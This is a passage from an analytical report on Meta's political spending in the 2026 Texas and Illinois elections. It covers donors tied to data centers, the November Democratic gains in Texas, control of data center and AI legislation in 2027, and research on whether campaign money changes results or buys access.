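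Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, thought Abbott was doing far too little. On 6 August he told The Texas Tribune that Republicans would lose some statewide elections because of data centers. He said Democrats had taken up the issue and were right about it. New laws could not take effect until September 2027, so Miller suspected Abbott of giving favored companies time to start their projects before the rules tightened for their competitors.

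Miller had his own reasons to be angry with Abbott, who had endorsed Nate Sheets, the challenger who beat Miller in the Republican primary. Sheets said little about data centers, while his Democratic opponent, Clayton Tucker, campaigned against them and attended community meetings around the state. Miller declined to say whom he would vote for, but said he might leave some Republican names unmarked.

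His suspicion about grandfathering is worth taking seriously, whatever his motives. A repeal limited to new applicants would spare every data center the state had already approved, including Meta's campuses, while making it more expensive for a competitor to build one.

### Abbott's data center donors

Abbott kept raising money from the data center industry while he criticized it. Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026), in *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, checked the business ties of everyone who had given $25,000 or more since July 2025 to Abbott or his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa. They found that about $9 million of Abbott's money, or 13 percent of what he raised in that time, came from donors with ties to data centers.

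Of the $9 million, $4.9 million came from people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers. One of the largest sums, a combined $1 million, came from Rhett Bennett and his company, Black Mountain, which is building large data centers across Texas. The other $4.1 million came from donors with indirect financial ties to data centers, so calling the full amount data center money would be an exaggeration.

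These donors gave Abbott $1.5 million in June, the month he called for an end to the tax break. After he announced the grid pause, they gave another $2.8 million, his biggest monthly total from the industry of the campaign. Those two months account for almost half of the $9 million.

The donors may have been trying to soften Abbott's next decisions. After ordering an audit, he still has to decide how strict it is and when approvals resume, and his recommendations to the Legislature leave plenty of room for exceptions. The donors may also have thought that Hinojosa would be worse for them. Or the totals may simply reflect that candidates raise more money as an election approaches. The totals fit all three explanations, and they don't show that Abbott changed any decision for his donors.

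The industry's money for Abbott was more than seven times what Meta spent on its twelve Texas candidates, so Meta's spending was small even by the standards of data center money in Texas state politics. Abbott still called for an end to the tax break.

### The Hood County question

Hood County's commissioners twice voted down a moratorium on new data centers in February, then decided to ask Attorney General Ken Paxton whether a county may impose one. It is unclear whether he answered. Texas courts give an attorney general's opinion weight but do not have to follow it.

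*Texas election results* (Evans, 2026) reports that Paxton lost the US Senate race to James Talarico, a Democrat, and that Democrats also won the attorney general's office. If the question is still open in January, a Democratic attorney general will take it over.

The new attorney general will also decide whether to sue a county over a moratorium. The Hood County commissioners worried about such a lawsuit, and a commissioner who voted no mainly for that reason might vote differently if the next attorney general seems unlikely to sue.

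### The Texas results in November

Democrats won the governorship, the lieutenant governorship and the Texas House on 3 November. Hinojosa defeated Abbott, who conceded on election night, according to *Texas election results* (Vasquez, 2026). Vikki Goodwin beat Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick. *A Flip In The Texas House* (Montoya Coggins, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped every statewide office, which would make Tucker the next agriculture commissioner.

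Republicans kept the Texas Senate. In the House, Democrats started with 62 of the 150 seats and needed 14 more for a majority. By the afternoon after the election, they were on course to gain 21, for a majority of 83 to 67, according to *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (Downey, 2026).

The results went even further than Miller predicted, but it is hard to say how much data centers contributed. Republicans lost almost everything that night, including offices with little connection to the issue, such as a US Senate seat, so the losses probably had more than one cause.

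All eight House members Meta backed were on the ballot, but early reports gave few district results, so it is unclear how most of them did. The four in the closest districts, Janie Lopez, Caroline Harris Davila, Lacey Hull and Morgan Meyer, were most at risk. They had won by 10 to 15 points in 2024, so each could lose if 5 to 8 of every 100 voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat.

Some of the surrounding results looked bad for the four. Angie Chen Button, who held the only Republican seat in Dallas County besides Meyer's, was trailing by several thousand votes. Hill Country News' *Democratic sweep reshapes Texas, Williamson County politics* (2026) covered the change in Williamson County, which contains Harris Davila's district. At least one of the four seems likely to have lost, although none of their districts is among the seven that Montoya Coggins discusses.

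Cole Hefner, Cody Harris, Helen Kerwin and Pat Curry were much safer. Democrats could win a comfortable majority in the House without coming close in districts as Republican as theirs.

In Bell County, home to Meta's Temple data center, Republican incumbent Hillary Hickland narrowly trailed Democrat Amelia Rabroker the morning after the election. Meta had not backed Hickland in the primary.

Meta's Texas Senate candidates, Trent Ashby, David Cook and Brett Ligon, were running for seats that Republicans had held. Ligon already had his, having won the special election in May. The Republican majority in the Senate is good news for Meta, but it does not by itself show that all three won in November. Democrat Ebony Turner won House District 96, the Tarrant County seat Cook was leaving to run for the Senate.

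Paul Kendrick, Meta's Illinois candidate, was the only one of the four Democrats to reach the general election. He was a strong favorite against Republican Justin Kumar because a Democrat was leaving the Chicago seat. The early reports on Texas do not include his result.

### A Democratic comptroller

Sarah Eckhardt, a Democratic state senator from Austin, won the race for Texas comptroller against Don Huffines, the Republican who had beaten Meta's candidate in March. She will be the first Democrat to run the office since 1999, according to *Democrat Sarah Eckhardt flips Texas comptroller seat* (Rodriguez, 2026). The headline of *Sarah Eckhardt unseats GOP Comptroller Don Huffines in historic victory for Democrats* (Serrano, 2026) suggests that Huffines had taken over as comptroller from Kelly Hancock before the election.

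Meta spent more on the comptroller's race than on any other in Texas, and it will now deal with a comptroller from the other party. Its Temple campus reaches its five-year mark in February 2027, soon after Eckhardt takes office, and the comptroller must then audit whether the campus met the conditions of its tax exemption.

Meta appears likely to pass, because the campus's reported size, cost and staffing are well above the legal minimums. The jobs requirement is the least certain, because Meta opened the rebuilt campus only in 2026, which leaves less time to hire. Eckhardt could audit more strictly or more quickly than her predecessors, but she cannot cancel a certification just because she dislikes the exemption.

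Eckhardt's forecasts could matter more than her audits, because the comptroller estimates how much money the state will have and legislators use the office's figures to judge what the exemption costs. A higher cost estimate would make repeal more tempting for members of both parties. Early coverage of her win focused on school vouchers, so it gives little indication of how she will handle data centers.

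### What happened to the rest of Meta's money

At the end of March, Meta's Republican committee, Forge the Future, and its Democratic one, Making Our Tomorrow, still had about $3.4 million between them, more than they had spent on the primaries in both states.

It is unclear whether either of the two partisan committees spent again in Texas or Illinois. Meta's summer refunds came from its umbrella and California committees, so the partisan committees could have kept their money for the general election, other states or later years. Their reports to the IRS and the two state agencies for the period after March would show any further spending.

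Meta had reasons to stay out of the Texas general election. Public opinion had moved against data centers since February, and an opponent could have used a Meta ad against the candidate it supported, as Demi Palecek had used the company's support for Adam Braun against him in Illinois. Meta's rule of backing incumbents and candidates for open seats would still have allowed it to spend, and several of the House members it had supported needed help in November.

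Meta was still active in state politics in California, where its committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, according to Anastasakos. That is roughly what Meta spent on all twelve Texas Republicans combined.

There is no evidence so far that Meta backed any Texas Democrats. All twelve candidates in Forge the Future's February filing were Republicans, according to Texas Scorecard. Making Our Tomorrow could have supported Democrats in Texas as well as in Illinois, and a few thousand dollars for a likely committee chair would have been a cheap precaution. In February, though, few people expected the House to change hands, and Downey reported that many of its own members were surprised when it did.

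### Who will control data center and AI bills in 2027

The session that begins in January will have a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, so every bill will need support from both parties.

| Office or chamber | In 2026 | From January 2027 | Main power over data center bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | Greg Abbott, Republican | Gina Hinojosa, Democrat | Signs or vetoes them |
| Lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick, Republican | Vikki Goodwin, Democrat | Presides over the Senate, under rules that senators set |
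| House | Republican majority | Democratic majority, probably 83 to 67 | Elects the speaker, who appoints committee chairs |
| Senate | Republican majority | Republican majority | Must pass every bill |
| Comptroller | A Republican | Sarah Eckhardt, Democrat | Runs the tax exemption and forecasts revenue |

Senfronia Thompson, a longtime Democratic representative from Houston, announced right after the election that she would run for speaker. Gene Wu, who chairs the House Democrats, supports her, as do Donna Howard and Jessica Gonzalez. A speaker needs 76 votes if all 150 members take part, so Thompson could lose seven Democrats and still win without any Republicans. Republicans would need nine Democrats to elect someone else, which is possible in Texas, where Dustin Burrows won with votes from both parties in 2025.

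A Democratic speaker would reduce the influence Meta might have expected from the House members it supported. Meyer had chaired the committee that handles tax bills, and Harris the one that handles water. Republicans barred Democrats from chairing committees in the 2025 session, and a new Democratic majority would have little reason to let Republicans chair them. Even if both men won re-election, they would probably return as minority members without chairmanships.

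The tax committee will be especially important because the Texas constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House. Repealing the data center exemption would probably count as a revenue bill. The Democrats could therefore decide whether a repeal bill reaches the Senate, and whether it covers existing data centers or only new ones.

It is less certain who will run the Senate. A Texas lieutenant governor chooses committee chairs and assigns bills to committees, but these powers come mostly from the Senate's rules. Downey reported that the Republican majority might adopt new rules to limit Goodwin. If it does, Republican senators will decide which data center bills move forward, even though Goodwin, a Democrat, will preside.

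The exemption could end even under Republican control. Joan Huffman, the Senate's finance chair, had already promised a bill to reform or repeal it, and before he lost, Abbott asked legislators to end it. Both parties could agree on a repeal, then argue about whether companies such as Meta should keep the tax breaks the state has already approved. The parties may disagree more about local control. Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Republican, helped stop the Hood County moratorium by arguing that counties have no power to impose one. A Democratic House could pass a bill giving them that power, but the Senate could block it.

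The Democrats who will hold the most power have said less about their plans than Huffman has. Thompson's announcement was about the speakership, not particular bills. Tucker was the most open opponent of data centers among the Democrats in Lozano Carver's report, but the agriculture commissioner does not vote on taxes or water law. Miller's remark that Democrats were "right on the issue" reflects the party's position in the campaign but gives little indication of which bills its leaders will put first.

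AI regulation is harder to predict than data center policy. Before passing the state's general AI law in 2025, legislators removed a requirement that companies assess the risks of some AI systems. A Democratic House might try to restore it, but the Senate would also have to agree. The Senate may include three new members elected with Meta's help, and its Republican majority passed the softer version only a year and a half ago.

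If the two chambers can't agree, the exemption stays, which would benefit Meta while it equips its $10 billion campus in El Paso. Even if they repeal it, Meta can probably keep buying servers free of state sales tax for at least the first eight months of 2027, because most new Texas laws take effect around September unless two thirds of both chambers vote for an earlier date.

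## Whether the money changed any result

Meta's spending could have helped the company by electing candidates who would otherwise have lost, or by making lawmakers more willing to listen to Meta, whoever won. It almost certainly didn't change who won any race. Whether it made lawmakers more willing to listen is harder to judge, because the Texas Legislature has not held a regular session since the primaries.

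### Twelve wins out of sixteen

Twelve of Meta's sixteen candidates won their primaries. Eight of the twelve were Texas House incumbents, who were unlikely to lose. Only two Republican House members lost renomination in 2026. If about 70 of the chamber's 88 Republicans ran again, a company that picked eight of them at random would have had a 78 percent chance of picking eight winners.

The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake had a similar record in Congress. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and that it spent about half of its $154.5 million backing losers.

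Meta's record looks much the same once the Texas House members are set aside:

| Races counted | Won | Rate | Share of Meta's money that backed losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 12 | 75 percent | About 46 percent |
| The eight outside the Texas House | 4 | 50 percent | About 52 percent |
| Of those eight, the two or three decided by fewer than 20 points | 0 | 0 percent | 100 percent |

The bottom row covers Jaime Andrade and Aja Kearney, and possibly Adam Braun, who finished at least 14 points behind the winner. This test is harsh because it would leave out any race that Meta's ads had turned from a close contest into a comfortable win. The middle row is a fairer test. Several of its eight races had three or more candidates, so picking the winner in half of them took some judgment, but predicting that a candidate will win is different from helping that candidate win.

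### How many votes the ads would have had to move

None of the eight races outside the Texas House was close. The table shows roughly how many voters in every 100 would have had to choose differently to change the result. Where those voters would switch between the top two candidates, the number is half the margin, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

| Candidate | Meta's spending | Result | Switches needed per 100 voters |
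|---|---|---|---|
| Trent Ashby | $194,000 | Won | 12 |
| Paul Kendrick | $230,000 | Won | 13 |
| David Cook | $174,000 | Won | 17, to force a runoff |
| Brett Ligon | $152,000 | Won | 25 |
| Jaime Andrade | About $74,000 | Lost | 6 |
| Aja Kearney | About $85,000 | Lost | 9 |
| Adam Braun | $172,000 | Lost | At least 7 |
| Kelly Hancock | $495,000 | Lost | 7 to force a runoff, 17 to tie |

Others also put far more money than Meta into most of the races where the sums are known. Don Huffines lent his campaign for comptroller $10 million for mail and airtime, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That was about twenty times what Meta spent on Hancock. One donor gave Ashby's opponent about ten times what Meta spent in that race. In Illinois, the sports-betting committee outspent Meta by roughly three to one on Braun and Kearney and five to one on Andrade. Kendrick's race is the exception,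 because Meta probably paid for all the outside advertising supporting him.

Advertising can move votes in contests like these. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, in which researchers chose at random which voters received a campaign's mail, calls or visits and compared them with voters who received none. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero, but campaigns did persuade voters in some primaries and ballot measures, probably because people there can't simply vote for their party.

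Voters also seem easier to persuade in races for little-known offices. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, a 2022 paper by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, covers general elections from 2000 to 2018. They worked partly by comparing neighboring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they belonged to different television markets. Ads had much larger effects in races for lower offices, including state treasurer, than in races for president. The Texas comptroller does much the same job as a state treasurer, so Meta's choice of races was sensible.

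The best guide to the size of the effect is an experiment in Texas. In early 2006, Governor Rick Perry's campaign let political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomize when its television ads started in each media market and how heavily they ran. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio, and the researchers polled about 1,000 voters a day. Their 2011 paper, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, found that the heaviest week of ads raised Perry's support by around five points, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

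A five-point effect would not have changed the comptroller race. Taking five points from Huffines would have left him with 52.4 percent, still enough to avoid a runoff. Ashby, Cook, Ligon and Kendrick would also have won with five points less. Andrade needed to win over only 6 voters in 100, but Meta's ads were a small addition to the political mail his district was already getting.

The estimate is rough, because Perry was a well-known governor advertising on television, while Meta paid mostly for mail and digital ads, often for little-known candidates, who might gain more from each ad. A larger effect is most likely in Kendrick's race, since $230,000 is a lot to spend in a small district. If 20,000 people voted there, Meta spent more than $11 per voter. The spending could well have added several points to Kendrick's lead, but he won by 25 points.

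In the Texas House races, Meta spent about $27,000 per candidate. At 60 cents per mailer, that pays for three mailings to 15,000 voters. Spending that small could have changed the result only in a very close race.

Money can also discourage rivals from running, which helps a candidate before any ad appears. That couldn't have happened in these primaries, because candidates in both states had filed by December 2025 and the public first heard of Meta's two partisan committees in February 2026. It could happen in 2028, when anyone thinking of challenging a legislator Meta has supported will know that the company might spend again.

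Hancock's defeat may not have hurt Meta much. In November, after Huffines had taken over as comptroller, The Texas Tribune reported that he had limited a tax on data. The comptroller's office projected that the limit would cost the state $18 billion. It is unclear how much of that Meta would save, but a technology company had little reason to fear a comptroller who gives up that much revenue.

### Whether the money buys access

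Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups were trying to spread a uniform pro-AI message in both parties, and that this would "certainly have an effect" on how members of Congress vote. He said he had written numerous papers showing that political money can influence members of both parties. Tiffany Muller of End Citizens United said the super PACs don't turn up in a race by accident, and that they spend because they are "expecting a return on that investment".

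Jorgensen and Muller were both talking about congressional races, but Jorgensen's description still fits Meta well, since the company set up a committee for each party, both with the same aim. Muller's argument shows what donors hope for, but companies often make bad investments. Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million within months of the primaries.

Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center said that after a large round of spending, policymakers in general will probably at least listen to the industry, and some may be afraid of angering it. That would include lawmakers the industry never helped. Meta gave them less to fear than most, because it promised not to try to unseat anyone. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress came largely from lawmakers' fear of its dominance, and that its losses in 2026 had weakened that influence. Meta's committee has the same problem on a smaller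 scale, because it lost three of its four races in Illinois, including one with an incumbent it was trying to protect.

There is good experimental evidence that donors get meetings. Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organization that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were donors. The organization chose at random whether to tell each office about the donations. Their 2016 paper, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, reports that senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the office knew about the donations.

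Meta could expect a smaller effect because its committees bought ads instead of giving to campaigns, and a company with three large campuses in Texas can probably get a meeting with most legislators anyway. It may lack access to new members or to Democrats who distrust it, but they are the least likely to have received its help.

Some of Meta's choices fit research on state legislatures. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (2018), Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall tracked contributions to state legislators as they joined and left committees. Industries gave more to members of the committees that regulated them, especially the chairs. Meta backed Morgan Meyer, whose committee handled tax bills, and Cody Harris, whose committee handled water. The pattern suggests what companies want from legislators, but it doesn't show whether their contributions secure it.

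Evidence that money changes legislators' votes is much weaker. In their 2003 paper *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect.

Brian Roberts's point about "kindred spirits" suggests that if a legislator already agreed with the donor, a friendly vote after the election doesn't show that the money changed the vote. Roberts added that new members may have little influence, and that the effect on policy depends on which party has the majority and which committees the winners join. He was talking about Congress, but his point about majorities also counts against Meta in Texas, where the winning House candidates it backed will be in the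 minority.

Nobody can yet tell whether Meta's money changes how legislators vote or whether the legislators it backed already agreed with the company. Kendrick, the only Meta-backed candidate who won in Illinois, wasn't in office when the state passed the social media fee three months after the primary. Texas legislators will start voting on data centers in 2027. The most informative votes will come from members who change an earlier position, or who vote differently from colleagues with similar districts and records. If the spending makes legislators more cautious, that will be harder to detect, because a legislator who decides not to file a bill leaves no vote to study.

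### How other AI-funded groups did

In Texas's congressional elections, groups favoring light AI regulation spent about $2.17 million on candidates in five districts and won all five in November, according to Transformer's figures. Groups favoring stronger safeguards spent about $2.89 million in three districts and won only one. About $2.5 million of that went to two districts where they supported Republicans but Democrats won in November.

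The groups that won all five races backed Republicans in seats that stayed Republican even in a year when the party lost every statewide office. Meta's safest Texas choices had the same advantage. These wins aren't evidence that Texans wanted less AI regulation.

In Illinois, the main committee favoring light regulation, Think Big, won one congressional primary and lost one. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC, on the other side of the AI debate, spent about $1 million against Think Big's losing candidate, Jesse Jackson Jr. Think Big's winner, Melissa Bean, got only 31.8 percent of the vote. The New Republic's opinion piece *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?* attributes her win partly to more progressive rivals splitting the rest. Kearney and Andrade both lost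 with more than 40 percent because each had only one opponent. A committee's record can therefore depend more on the number of candidates in a race than on what the committee buys.

Nationally, AI companies had received very little in return for their spending across 35 elections by late June, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, the network that wants light AI regulation, spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, which she lost in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

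### Whether the money put voters off

Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. The AI networks seem to have expected some of this. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center buildout.

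All this is strong evidence that many voters disliked data centers, but weaker evidence that they punished candidates for receiving the industry's money. A voter can oppose a nearby data center without knowing or caring who paid for a flyer. After the Illinois primaries, Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people were wary of the technology but "don't know what to think yet". Public opinion may have hardened by November, but Meta's candidates in Illinois had already won or lost by then.

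It is also hard to tell whether money decided New York's best-known AI race. Alex Bores, who wanted stronger AI rules, lost his congressional primary after Leading the Future spent heavily against him. But Public First, the network backed by Anthropic, spent nearly twice as much supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against treating the result as a simple success for AI money.

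California is the best evidence against a general backlash. At least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in its legislature in November, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*. Some of them may have been sure to win anyway, as the House members Meta backed in Texas were in March. Still, technology money was clearly not enough to make a Democrat lose in a state where voters had many chances to hear about it.

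The results for Meta's candidates in Illinois don't fit a simple backlash either. Kendrick received the most from Meta and won easily, while Andrade and Kearney received the least and lost. Perhaps Kendrick's opponents made Meta's support less of an issue than Demi Palecek did in her race against Braun, or perhaps he was strong enough to win despite it.

The three losers also had the sports-betting industry's backing and faced strong opponents. Andrade was also burdened by his campaign's misleading mailers about immigration enforcement. Any of these factors could explain the defeats without Meta, and four races are far too few to separate their effects. Surveys asking voters which ads they had seen and who they thought had paid for them would help. Without such surveys, there is much reason to suspect that Meta's money hurt a candidate only in Braun's case, because Palecek told voters about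 it.
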